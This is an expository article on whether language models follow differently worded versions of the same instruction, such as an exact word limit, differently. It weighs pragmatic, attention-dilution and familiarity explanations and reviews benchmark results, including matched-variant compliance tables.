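# Do language models treat the form of an instruction as evidence about what the principal wants?

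## What the question means

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text, and people direct them with instructions in ordinary language. The same instruction can take many shapes. Suppose someone asks a model why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains and wants the answer in exactly eight words. ("Water boils at a lower temperature up there" would do.) The requirement might read in any of these ways:

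| Manner | Wording |
|---|---|
| Curt | Exactly eight words. |
| Long | When you write your answer to this question, keep count of the words, because the finished answer has to contain eight of them, with none left over and none missing. |
| Numbered | 1. Answer the question. 2. Use exactly eight words. |
| Polite | Could you please answer in exactly eight words? |
| In capitals | ANSWER IN EXACTLY EIGHT WORDS. |

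An answer that meets one of these five versions meets them all. Experiments can test whether a model treats them alike, producing eight-word answers equally often whichever version it gets. It is harder to say whether it should. A careful human assistant might not, because capitals from a manager who never uses them suggest that an overlong answer has already caused a problem. If the form carries information like this, a model that ignores it serves its user worse. But a model that follows one version more faithfully than another is just unreliable if the user only had caps lock on or copied the rule from a template.

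### Content, form and strictness

The *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions the model ought to serve, such as a developer who builds a product on it or a user who types a question. The *content* of an instruction is what must be true of the model's output or action to satisfy the instruction. In the example here, the answer must have eight words. The *form* of an instruction is everything else about how the principal expresses it, including wording, length, layout, numbering, tone and emphasis. *Matched variants*, such as the five in the table, are versions of one instruction that differ in form but have the same content.

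Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. Their "directive" specifies only the task ("Describe only the benefits of autonomous cars"), while the framing around it conveys social cues ("I'm in a crisis situation and desperately need you to:"). They keep the framing in a separate prefix that can go in front of any task, because rewriting an instruction can easily make it more specific, and then nobody can tell whether the tone or the extra detail changed the model's behaviour.

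*Compliance* is whether an output satisfies the instruction's content, and researchers usually report it as a rate. If an instruction asks for eight words and 90 of 100 answers have eight words, compliance is 90 per cent. The *wording gap* is the compliance rate for the matched variant that is followed most often minus the rate for the one followed least often.

*Strictness* is how far the model lets an instruction prevail over competing aims and how few exceptions it allows. The pasta question hardly tests it, because eight words are enough for the answer. A full list of the names of the Sun and its planets, however, takes nine. A strict model would leave out a name to stay within eight words, while a lax one would give all nine. So a model could score perfectly on easy questions under all five wordings and still treat the capitals as more binding when the limit conflicts with a complete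 answer. Geng and colleagues design their measurements around this difficulty. They argue that when models comply almost perfectly under every framing, the framing can make a visible difference only if there is a competing instruction.

"Must" and "should" lie on the border between content and form. "You must answer in eight words" and "You should answer in eight words" differ by only one word, but engineers who write internet standards treat this as a difference of content. In RFC 2119, Bradner defines MUST as an absolute requirement, while SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances. By those definitions, the nine-name list violates the "must" version but may well be acceptable under the "should" version. *RFC 2119 Clarification* (Leiba, 2017) limits the defined meanings to the words in capitals, so in lower case they keep their normal English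 meanings.

Chat users have not agreed to any such convention, and their "should" may be an order, a recommendation or a habit of speech. An experimenter who swaps one word for the other therefore cannot be sure that the content of the instruction stayed the same. Lower compliance with "should" may reflect a correct interpretation of the word.

### How an instruction reaches the model

A model often has more than one principal at a time. The developer of an application usually writes a *system prompt*, which is text that the application places before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. In a quiz app, it might contain the eight-word rule for every answer. The user's messages come after it. The model receives both as one sequence, with special markers between the parts, and developers commonly train models to follow the system prompt when the two conflict. A rule's position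 is therefore a clue to whose rule it is. Geng and colleagues put both of their competing instructions in a single user message because splitting them between the system prompt and the user message would also have indicated which one ranked higher.

Before the model processes the sequence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, which can be common words, fragments of rarer ones, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives only these numbers. Changing the form of an instruction nearly always changes them. "EIGHT" and "eight" are different inputs, and a word in capitals often breaks into more tokens than the same word in lower case. A numbered list adds digits, full stops and line breaks.

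The model then generates its reply one token at a time. At each step, it draws on the earlier text through a mechanism called *attention*, a technical term that does not imply awareness. For the current position, the model computes a score for every token so far, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer of the model runs many of these calculations in parallel, each with different scores.

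Because the weights add up to one, some tokens can gain weight only if others lose it. Other things equal, extra text therefore takes some weight from a rule, but how much depends on the scores. If all tokens scored the same, a ten-token rule would hold a tenth of the weight in a prompt of 100 tokens and a hundredth in a prompt of 1,000. Training makes the scores differ, though, and if each token of the rule weighed fifty times as much as an ordinary one, the rule would hold about a third of the weight in the longer prompt.

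Language models learn to follow instructions through training, and *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages. First, pre-training on large collections of text teaches the model to predict how a text continues. A model at this stage might continue "Answer in exactly eight words" with another exam question, because such lines are often followed by one in print. *Instruction tuning* then trains the model on curated pairs of inputs and outputs, until a suitable reply becomes the likely continuation of a request. Preference optimisation typically follows, shifting the model towards the responses that people preferred when they compared two.

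This sequence doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to disregard form, because the model learns from whatever phrasings the examples contain. If most length limits in the training pairs read "Answer in at most N words", the model gets the most practice with that phrasing.

### Checking compliance by program

A program can easily check whether an answer has exactly eight words by splitting it at the spaces and counting the pieces. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called IFEval on this idea in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of "verifiable instruction", such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, or an answer without commas, and a simple program checks whether each answer complies. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a language model used as a grader can be wrong. It is also unclear what standard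 any grader should apply to a request to "write with a funny tone".

Even word limits can be hard to check. A model asked for eight words may give a good eight-word answer but put "Sure, here it is:" on the line above. Under IFEval's strict check, that response has twelve words and fails. The loose check runs the same test on eight versions of the response: the original and those made by removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. If any version passes, the response passes. The answer with the friendly opening therefore passes, but so does an answer that really was too long if removing a line happens to leave eight words. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

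This choice matters when comparing wordings. A polite request could lead the model to add a polite preamble, and a strict count that includes the preamble would then show lower compliance with the polite variant, even if the answer itself had eight words every time.

IFEval also scores responses by prompt and by instruction. If a prompt contains three instructions and the model follows two, the prompt counts as a failure, but the instruction-level score is two out of three.

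Zhou and colleagues also recognized that phrasing could affect scores. If they had added rules in stock wording to each task, a high score might have shown only that a model handled a certain phrasing well. They therefore used a language model to reword the prompts and edited the results by hand. Rewording keeps the average score from depending on one stock wording, but the effect of any particular wording remains unmeasured because the tasks change along with the words. Measuring that effect requires matched variants of one rule on the same tasks.

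Later benchmarks kept the method but used a wider range of constraints; *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives IFBench, from 2025, as an example. Training now uses such checks too. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among the methods for improving precise instruction following. In this training, the model earns a reward when its output passes the check, which gives it more practice with whatever phrasings the training prompts contain.

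### What people read into wording

The case for treating an instruction's form as evidence comes from the study of human conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) introduced the term *implicature* for what a speaker conveys beyond what the words state. In one example, a driver beside a stalled car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be true even if the garage were shut. But the passer-by seems to be cooperating, and his remark would be irrelevant unless he thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell. He also knows that the driver can work this out, so the driver may take him to mean it.

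This reasoning rests on Grice's Cooperative Principle, which holds that speakers make the contribution that the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. Its more specific maxims concern how much to say, truth, relevance and manner, which covers clarity, brevity and order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry notes that Grice's term "implicature" applies to statements, though people also convey things indirectly by asking and ordering. Grice wanted the scheme to cover talk that directs the actions of others.

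Many implicatures survive rewording. If the passer-by had said "You'll find a garage just past that bend", the driver would have drawn the same conclusion. *Manner implicatures* are the exception because, as Rett (2020) explains in *Manner implicatures and how to spot them*, the hearer also reasons from how something is said. Grice imagines a reviewer who could have written that Miss X sang "Home sweet home" but instead writes that she produced a series of sounds closely matching its score. Readers wonder why he chose the longer wording and conclude that the singing was dreadful. Matched variants have the same content, so a reader who draws different conclusions from them is making this kind of inference.

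Horn's *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language* generalises the pattern as the "division of pragmatic labor". Given two expressions for the same thing, the short and ordinary one tends to go with the stereotypical situation, and the longer or less usual one with situations outside the stereotype. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests that he did it directly, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests that he did it indirectly. The linguist Stephen Levinson has a similar principle, that speakers use marked (more complex or less usual) expressions to indicate abnormal situations. The long version of the eight-word rule is marked in this sense, so a reader might infer that its writer has some unusual need for precision.

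The principle shows only that a longer form might carry extra meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from W. Davis that long synonyms often suggest nothing extra: "adult female horse" carries the same implications as "mare". Horn remarks that a speaker who picks the more complex form always has a sufficient reason, but the reason varies. A long instruction may come from someone who cares a great deal, from a lawyer, or from someone who writes every instruction that way. Insistence can also weaken a message, as when Grice describes a speaker who volunteers so much assurance that the hearer begins to doubt whether he is certain. Even a model with a perfect command of human pragmatics would need to know something about the writer before it could conclude much from the length of a rule.

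Yu and colleagues apply this idea to models using what linguists call *alternatives*, the other ways a speaker could have said much the same thing. For example, a colleague asked about going to the gym can reply "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" or can plainly say yes and admit to slacking off lately. Both replies mean yes, and the model has to explain what the speaker intends by each and why someone would choose it over the other.

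Many polite requests are not worded as requests. "Can you open the window?" literally asks about ability, but a listener who only answers "yes" has misunderstood it. This is called an *indirect request*. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker’s intention* gives the examples "Isn't it cold in here?" and "It's cold in here", either of which can be a request to turn on the heater; speakers favour such forms because they sound more polite. *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism* separates conventional forms such as "Can you…?" from hints such as "I forgot their address", which are requests only in the right context.

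The polite variant in the table is of the conventional kind, and its content is clear. "The label only has room for eight words" would not be a matched variant, because seven words would also fit and the reader has to work out whether seven would be acceptable.

### Three explanations of a difference

Three accounts could explain why a model might comply more often with one of the five wordings than with another. On the *pragmatic account*, models infer from an instruction's form what the writer wants and how much it matters. On the *attention-dilution account*, form changes how much of the model's attention the instruction gets. On the *familiarity account*, models follow some phrasings better because training contained more instructions phrased that way.

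The explanation affects whether the difference is a fault. Geng and colleagues see sensitivity to framing as a problem when it overrides the intended controls or when nobody has measured it, but not as a flaw in itself, since people also respond to urgency and authority. *Form-invariant instruction following* means following matched variants equally well when their difference in form carries no information about what the principal wants. A model can meet that standard and still take capitals seriously from a manager who otherwise never uses them. It fails if it drops the eight-word rule because the surrounding text was long or the phrasing was rare in training. If a model gave eight-word answers more often to the version in capitals, that alone would not show why, since capitals could signal importance, draw more attention weight, or resemble rules the model had practised.

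## What each explanation predicts

To choose between the three accounts, a tester should write down what each one predicts before running the experiment, and include conditions where the predictions differ.

### Form as evidence about the writer

The usual way to make the pragmatic account precise is to treat the model as a listener who applies Bayes' rule:

P(want | form) ∝ P(form | want) × P(want)

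P(want), the *prior*, is the probability the listener assigns to the writer wanting a certain thing before seeing the form of the instruction. P(form | want) is how often a writer who wanted that thing would use that form. The listener multiplies the two for each thing the writer might want, then rescales the products to add up to one. The result, P(want | form), is the *posterior*.

Suppose the prior probability that a rule is strict is 0.5, and the writer puts 60 per cent of strict rules in capitals but only 20 per cent of the others. The probability that a rule is strict and in capitals is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability that it is not strict and in capitals is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The posterior probability that a rule in capitals is strict is therefore 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the writer capitalises every rule, capitals are equally likely for both kinds, so the posterior stays at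 0.5.

When the writer is selective, ordinary type is also evidence. For a plain rule, the calculation gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for "strict" and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the alternative, so the posterior for "strict" is one third. Capitals on one rule should therefore make the plain rules beside it look more optional. Capitals add less when the prior is already high. If a rule keeps nuts out of a recipe for someone with an allergy, the listener might start at 0.9, and capitals would raise that only to 0.96. On the pragmatic account, form should matter most where the content leaves the rule's importance in doubt.

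A model seldom has information about a writer's habits, but it can estimate them from the prompt. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the writer capitalises everything and a 90 per cent chance that the writer is selective, as above. A selective writer capitalises 40 per cent of rules overall, so would capitalise five rules out of five in about one prompt in a hundred, while the other writer would always do so. A model that sees five capitalised rules out of five should therefore be about 92 per cent sure that the capitals are a habit, and the probability that any given rule is strict is 0.52. If the prompt has only one rule, in capitals, that probability is about 0.70. Capitalising all five rules therefore gives almost no evidence that any one of them is strict, even if nobody explains the writer's habit to the model.

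Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, built a listener that reasons in this way about route directions. In one example, the directions are to walk along the blue carpet, passing two objects. An ordinary instruction-following network walks too far, because the longer path also passes two objects. The pragmatic listener stops earlier, since a person who meant the longer path could more easily have written "go to the sofa". One network proposes and scores 40 routes. A second network, trained to write directions, scores how probable the human's words would be for each route, and the system picks the route with the best combination of the two scores.

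The pragmatic system raised accuracy on directions through virtual hallways by 3 to 5 percentage points for single sentences and by 9 to 11 points for longer sequences. In three other settings, where people gave instructions for changing things such as coloured beakers, the gains were 2.3, 1.8 and 0 points. The pragmatic system also beat an equally large group of ordinary listener networks, so the gain did not come just from using more networks.

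Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked people to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. The guide could see the tourist's first patch, but some tourists would go on to other patches alone. The guide either told each tourist to take a particular mushroom or described what a feature was worth, for example that spotted mushrooms are worth one point. Given an instruction, a literal listener takes the named mushroom where it can and picks at random in patches without it. A pragmatic listener infers what the guide values from the guide's choice of words, and uses those values to choose mushrooms in every patch.

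Over 2,772 messages from 99 people, the literal reading averaged 0.79 points in future patches and the best pragmatic reading averaged 0.94. Pragmatic reading added 0.42 points on instructions but lost 0.07 on descriptions. A likely reason for the loss is that the listener expected guides to exaggerate whenever that would help the tourist, but they nearly always gave the true value. Sumers and colleagues warn that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences. A language model makes the same kind of mistake when it interprets capitals from a stuck caps lock as urgency.

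These experiments show that treating an instruction as evidence can help a machine serve the person who gave it, but not that today's language models treat instructions this way. In both cases the researchers built the pragmatic step into the system, and the listener inferred a route or a set of values, not how strict a rule was.

### The arithmetic of dilution

The attention-dilution account doesn't assume that the model infers anything about the writer. If every token has the same attention score, a rule's share of attention falls as the prompt grows, so a 20-token rule gets 10 per cent in a 200-token prompt but 1 per cent in a 2,000-token one. *LaPA²* (2025) derives this kind of decline by assuming that scores follow the same distribution at every position. Real scores don't, but in the paper's measurements, the weight on a fixed piece of text still fell in roughly this way as the sequence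 grew.

Raising the instruction's score can undo the loss. If the weight of each of its 20 tokens is multiplied by 11, they count as 220 against 1,980 others, which restores their share to 10 per cent. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes a method that multiplies an instruction's weight by its target share divided by its current share. Here that factor would be ten, giving 200 out of 2,180, or 9.2 per cent, which is slightly too low because the extra weight also increases the total. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues explain in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) that adding a constant B to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^B before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A factor of 11 therefore requires adding only about 2.4 to each token's score.

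Training can easily produce differences of that size. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proves that if attention scores have a limit, the prompt's share of attention must eventually shrink in proportion as the text gets longer. But in the early layers of one small trained model, the typical gap between the highest and lowest scores was 17 to 18, which makes the largest weight more than ten million times the smallest. With gaps that large, the proof doesn't usefully limit the prompt's share for texts of any length that people actually use.

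Whether dilution harms compliance therefore has to be tested. Xiang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, a system prompt to answer only in French and let it write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French was 31 per cent, and it rose to 94 per cent after an adjustment that raised the system prompt's attention scores as the text grew. The rule's wording was the same both times, so attention alone can affect compliance. However, the rule was diluted by the model's own reply, not by a change in the rule's form.

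*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) proposes a variant of the account in which instructions compete mainly with one another. A reasoning procedure that makes up most of a 10-line prompt may have less influence in a 60-line prompt, particularly when it competes with urgent-sounding lines such as a word limit in capitals. The paper suggests this mechanism but does not measure it. A tester needs to specify which variant is being tested, because meaningless text should do as much harm as extra rules only if all text competes equally.

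Longer wording causes a similar problem. "Exactly eight words" has three words, and the long version of that rule in the opening example has 30. If the prompt contained 97 other words and every word had the same attention score, the short version would get 3 per cent of the attention and the long one 24 per cent. But the share for the word "eight" would fall from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. So the account predicts higher compliance if the rule's total share matters, and lower compliance if the key word's share matters. Unless the tester picks one of these beforehand, no result could count against the account.

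### Familiar phrasing

Under the familiarity account, predictions depend on how common each wording was in the training data. *Adam's Law* (2026) postulates that models understand wording better if it was frequent in pre-training. Because many models' training data is secret, the paper estimates frequency from public text. A tester could use the same method to rank variants of a rule, and predict higher compliance with the more frequent wordings.

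Some evidence counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which prompts work better the more they resemble the training data. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that choosing the best paraphrase of each prompt could improve LLaMA 3 8B's performance by 21.1 per cent, but most of the highly successful paraphrases were no more similar to the training data than the original prompts. This isn't decisive for rules, because the paper measured success at tasks, and a phrasing can resemble the training text overall without being one that the model often practised obeying.

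### Predictions side by side

The table gives the predicted change in compliance compared with a short, plain version of the same rule. The predictions for dilution assume that compliance depends on the rule's total share of attention.

| Change | Pragmatic | Attention dilution | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer wording | Higher if the writer is usually brief; no change if the writer is always wordy | Higher | Lower if the phrasing is rare in training |
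| Emphasis on one rule | Higher for that rule, lower for plain rules nearby | Higher for that rule, lower for everything else | Higher only if training often had rules emphasised in this way |
| Emphasis on every rule | Little or no change | Higher if most of the prompt is not rules | Depends on how common such prompts were |
| Nonsense padding | No change | Lower, and more so with more padding | Lower, because the prompt is unusual |
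| Emphasis with a stated innocent cause | The effect of emphasis disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains |

Higher compliance with an emphasised rule is consistent with every explanation. Lower compliance with the plain rules around it is consistent with both the pragmatic account and dilution. A more useful test of these two is whether the model neglects other parts of the prompt. Capitals on a rule about length give a reader no reason to neglect the facts in an attached document, whereas dilution takes weight from those facts too. Guardieiro and colleagues, who boost attention artificially, warn that too strong a boost can suppress details that the task needs.

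Emphasising every rule is a better test, provided that the rules make up only a small part of the prompt. Suppose capitals triple a token's weight, and a 2,000-token prompt contains five rules of 20 tokens each. Capitalising one rule raises its share of attention from 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent, and capitalising all five gives each 2.7 per cent. The dilution account therefore predicts that nearly all of the gain survives, while the Bayesian listener account predicts that it nearly vanishes. If the prompt contains only the five rules, each gets a fifth of the attention whether all are in capitals or none are, and the two accounts again make the same prediction.

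Nonsense padding can distinguish the dilution explanation from the pragmatic one, because random syllables contain no evidence about what the writer wants. Distinguishing dilution from familiarity also requires a test with ordinary, irrelevant prose of the same length, which should do less harm than nonsense if unfamiliarity is the problem. Geng and colleagues found that nonsense shifted responses by itself, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

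### Giving the form an innocent cause

The test that best separates these explanations keeps the capitals but adds a note that accounts for them, such as "our export tool capitalises everything". Strict and lax rules are then equally likely to appear in capitals, so the Bayesian listener returns to its prior about how strict the rule is. The other two accounts don't predict that the effect will disappear, because the rule's tokens are unchanged.

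A tester needs the rule in plain type and in capitals, each with and without a note explaining the formatting. For the plain version, the note could be "our export tool removes all capitals". Suppose that without notes the model follows the plain rule 70 per cent of the time and the capitalised rule 82 per cent of the time, and that with notes the figures are 75 and 76. The gap has then shrunk from 12 points to one, as the pragmatic account predicts. If the gap instead stayed at about 12 points, the prediction would have failed.

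The note has to fit what the model sees. A template that capitalises the last line could explain why only one rule is in capitals, but a tool that capitalises everything could not. The note should also explain the capitals without asking the model to ignore them, or the test will measure obedience to a new instruction. Because the note adds text, the conditions without one need a remark of the same length that is unrelated to capitals, such as "our export tool runs every evening".

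*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews several similar tests that psychologists have run on people. A listener who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally expects a short cup to be there too, and looks at the tall one sooner if a short one is there. Grodner and Sedivy (2011) found no sign of this inference when they told listeners that the speaker had an impairment that causes language and social problems. However, that speaker also misnamed objects, and Gardner and colleagues (2021) later found that odd descriptions and wrong names had the same effect even when listeners were given no explanation for them.

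Bosker and colleagues (2014) came closer to isolating the cause. When a native speaker said "uh", listeners looked towards the object with the less common name, such as a sewing machine rather than a hand. They did not do so for a speaker introduced as non-native, who had imitated the native recordings sentence by sentence. The hesitation was the same, but listeners could now attribute it to the speaker being non-native. The accent also differed, so the introduction alone may not explain the whole effect.

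No published study appears to have run the innocent-cause test on language models. The nearest, *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models stop drawing an inference when a speaker proves unreliable. The models built structures from coloured blocks, following instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. It was always safe to assume that the missing detail matched the previous structure when the speaker was Pragmatic Pia, but with the other speaker, Literal Lisa, that assumption was right in only four of twelve such cases. The models had to learn this difference from feedback after each attempt.

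GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reported less confidence in their guesses with Lisa. In a second experiment, they could give up 5 points to ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Asking and then building correctly earned a net 5 points, while guessing earned 10 with Pia and lost about 3 on average with Lisa. The sensible policy was to guess with Pia and ask Lisa, but the models asked too often regardless of the speaker, or guessed when they should have asked.

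This experiment concerned missing details and a speaker's track record, not a stated reason for an instruction's form, but it affects how to read an innocent-cause test. If the effect of capitals survives the note, the model may never have drawn an inference from them, or it may have drawn one and failed to withdraw it. Asking the model how important the rule seems would help distinguish these cases, but researchers would still need to measure compliance, since Bila and colleagues found that judgement and action diverged.

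### How the accounts can be true together

The pragmatic account concerns what a model infers from an instruction's form, while dilution concerns how the instruction affects the output. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention passes information between positions in the text. So if a model infers that a capitalised rule is strict, it could well act on this by giving the rule more attention as it writes. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that capitalising a word can increase the attention it gets, but this is compatible with both accounts.

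The explanations differ on what determines the rule's weight. If capitals attract attention directly, the note about the export tool should leave the weight almost unchanged. If the weight reflects an inference about the writer, the note should reduce it. The note can have this effect because attention scores depend on what earlier layers have gathered from the preceding text. The note should come before the rule because the model's representation of the rule can't include information from later text, although the positions where the model writes its answer can draw on both.

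Familiarity may also contribute. People often capitalise what matters to them, so a model could learn from its training data that capitalised rules are usually strict. It would act like a Bayesian listener who assumes that every writer has the same average habits. In the earlier example, it would reach the correct 0.75 for the selective writer, but would also stay at 0.75 after reading that an export tool had produced the capitals. Such a model treats form as evidence of what people in general want, but does not adjust for the particular principal it is serving.

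## Varying the wording and length of one instruction

A tester has to show that a model follows one version of a rule more often than another before asking why, and that takes matched variants of the rule. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test called WISE from sets of such variants, mainly of rules that ask for an exact number of words, and ran it on up to thirteen models from seven providers.

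### Building matched variants

WISE has 100 short tasks, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system. Each task has a fixed target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and only the sentence that states the target changes. The same program checks every response by splitting the whole output at the spaces and counting the pieces, so a heading or an introductory phrase adds to the total. There is no system prompt, outputs stop at 120 tokens, and each model has its own sampling settings, which stay the same across wordings.

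The newest model in the test, Claude Opus 4.8, came out in May 2026. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it could not draft an answer and count the words before replying. Its scores may therefore understate how well it can meet a word limit.

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a compliant answer once and a non-compliant one the next time. Zhan and colleagues collected three outputs for every combination of model, task and wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 per cent of variation to this randomness, and warns that anyone who compares single outputs may mistake it for an effect of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much changes to a prompt affect correctness, has only one run per prompt, so its estimate of the prompt's influence is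 an upper limit.

All the variants should also run at about the same time. DeepSeek Chat followed the plain rule "Answer using exactly N words" 36.3 and 34.0 per cent of the time in two of the WISE experiments, but 49.3 per cent of the time in a third. The provider may have changed the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" between experiments. A tester who compared the plain wording from the third experiment with a variant from the first could have reported a 13-point effect of wording where none existed.

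People also have to confirm that the variants have the same content. Five annotators read six of the WISE wordings with each of the four targets, and judged whether each instruction required exactly the target number of words. They said yes every time for the plain rule and for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", and 90 to 95 per cent of the time for the other four. These answers support the claim that the content is the same. The annotators also rated clarity, naturalness, ambiguity and complexity, but not how much the writer seemed to care about the rule, so their answers don't show whether a reasonable reader would find some wordings stricter than others.

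### Measuring the difference

For each set of variants, Zhan and colleagues report the wording gap, the *mean compliance* (the average of the variants' compliance rates) and the *worst-form compliance* (the lowest of those rates). If a model follows three variants 90, 84 and 60 per cent of the time, its mean compliance is 78 per cent, its worst-form compliance is 60 per cent and its wording gap is 30 points. The mean overstates compliance for a user who always writes the third variant.

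Worst-form compliance and the gap depend heavily on which variants the tester thought of. Claude Opus 4.8 has a gap of only 4 points across the six main WISE wordings, but almost 57 points across a second set of six that shares two wordings with the first.

Chance also inflates the gap, because the difference between the highest and lowest rates can never be negative. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of complying under each of the six wordings, and the tester collects 100 independent outputs for each. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the expected gap is about 13 points even though the true gap is zero.

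Outputs are often not independent, which makes the error larger. With 100 tasks and three outputs per task, a tester has 300 outputs, and a compliance rate near 50 per cent would have a standard error of 2.9 points if they were independent. But if the three outputs for a task always pass or fail together, there are effectively only 100 observations, and the standard error is 5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such "clustered" standard errors, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, notes that they can be more than three times the usual ones. A common remedy, used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), is to resample whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Testing each wording on the same tasks makes the error in the difference between two wordings smaller, because a hard task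 lowers compliance under every wording and much of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other.

For the exact-count results, Zhan and colleagues draw providers at random with replacement, then models from each provider, then tasks for each model. They keep all the wordings and outputs for a task together and recompute the difference between two wordings. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Compliance with "Avoid using any number of words other than N" is 20.5 points below compliance with the plain rule (interval 29.0 to 12.9 points below). Resampling only the tasks narrows the interval to between 23.1 and 17.8 points below, but that interval applies only to the models tested. The wider one also allows for chance in which models and providers were included.

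### Ten ways to ask for exactly N words

The table pools eleven models. Zhan and colleagues left out two Gemini models because their saved outputs averaged about three words whatever the target, possibly due to a fault in how the experiment extracted the replies.

| Wording | Set | Compliance (%) | Change from plain rule, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | Main | 50.1 | +0.7 (−2.2 to +4.5) |
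| Answer using exactly N words. | Main | 49.5 | (plain rule) |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | Main | 46.9 | −2.6 (−6.3 to +3.2) |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | Main | 40.8 | −8.6 (−14.6 to −2.6) |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | Main | 39.0 | −10.4 (−17.1 to −4.4) |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | Second | 36.9 | −12.2 (−18.1 to −6.1) |
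| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | Second | 34.0 | −15.2 (−23.2 to −9.6) |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | Main | 28.9 | −20.5 (−29.0 to −12.9) |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | Second | 25.2 | −23.9 (−32.3 to −16.6) |
| Use no word count except N. | Second | 18.7 | −30.5 (−38.9 to −22.6) |

For the six main wordings, mean compliance is 42.5 per cent, worst-form compliance is 28.9 per cent and the gap is 21.2 points. When the plain rule was repeated in the second set, compliance was 49.2 per cent, so a 30-point drop is far larger than the change from rerunning the same wording.

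The scores track how much of the phrase "exactly N words" each wording keeps. The three wordings that keep it whole score between 47 and 50 per cent. The four that keep "N words" but drop "exactly" score between 34 and 41, and the three where "words" no longer follows the number score below 30. Negation by itself doesn't explain the drops, because the double negative at the top does as well as the plain rule. The word "avoid" doesn't explain them either, because it appears both in a wording that barely lowers the score and in one that lowers it by 24 points.

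The familiarity account seems to explain this pattern, since "exactly N words" is presumably the stock way to set such a limit. But Zhan and colleagues did not predict the pattern or test it, and a pattern noticed afterwards in ten wordings could easily be luck. A simple check would use new wordings, some with the stock phrase inside an odd sentence and others with the phrase broken up in a natural one. Counting the phrases in a public training corpus would also help.

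These numbers give little support to the pragmatic account. "Never" is more emphatic than "do not", but it gains only 2 points. "Do not fail to" sounds insistent but gains less than one point. A model might interpret "avoid" as a preference, but then it should do so in every wording that contains the word.

Some failures look more like plain misunderstanding. Under "Use no word count except N", 9.3 per cent of outputs had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5 per cent under the plain rule. DeepSeek Chat, asked for five words, wrote only "Jupiter". Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct five-word answer "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the plain rule, but added a sixth word, "here", under "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

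### Longer wording and later numbers

The ten wordings differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of length, so Zhan and colleagues added two affirmative versions as controls. One is longer: "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." The other is about as long but puts the number at the end: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N."

The nine models tested followed the plain rule 54.9 per cent of the time, the longer version 48.2 per cent and the version with the late number 36.7 per cent. They followed "Avoid using any number of words other than N" 33.8 per cent of the time, so the late-number version, though purely affirmative, lowered compliance nearly as much as the "avoid" wording.

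If compliance depends on the rule's total share of attention, a longer rule should have raised it, but compliance fell. Dilution does predict a fall if compliance depends on the share that goes to the number itself. With eight words of task text and equal weight for every word, that share drops from 7.7 per cent in the plain version to 5.3 per cent in the longer one. But the share is only slightly lower in the version with the late number, at 5.0 per cent, so simple dilution can't explain why compliance there was another 11.5 points lower.

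The pragmatic account also has trouble explaining the drops, because extra length should suggest either more care or nothing. The word "should", which appears in both controls, might sound softer than a command, but that could explain only the first drop. Familiarity is consistent with both drops if models have had less training on rules that end in a bare number.

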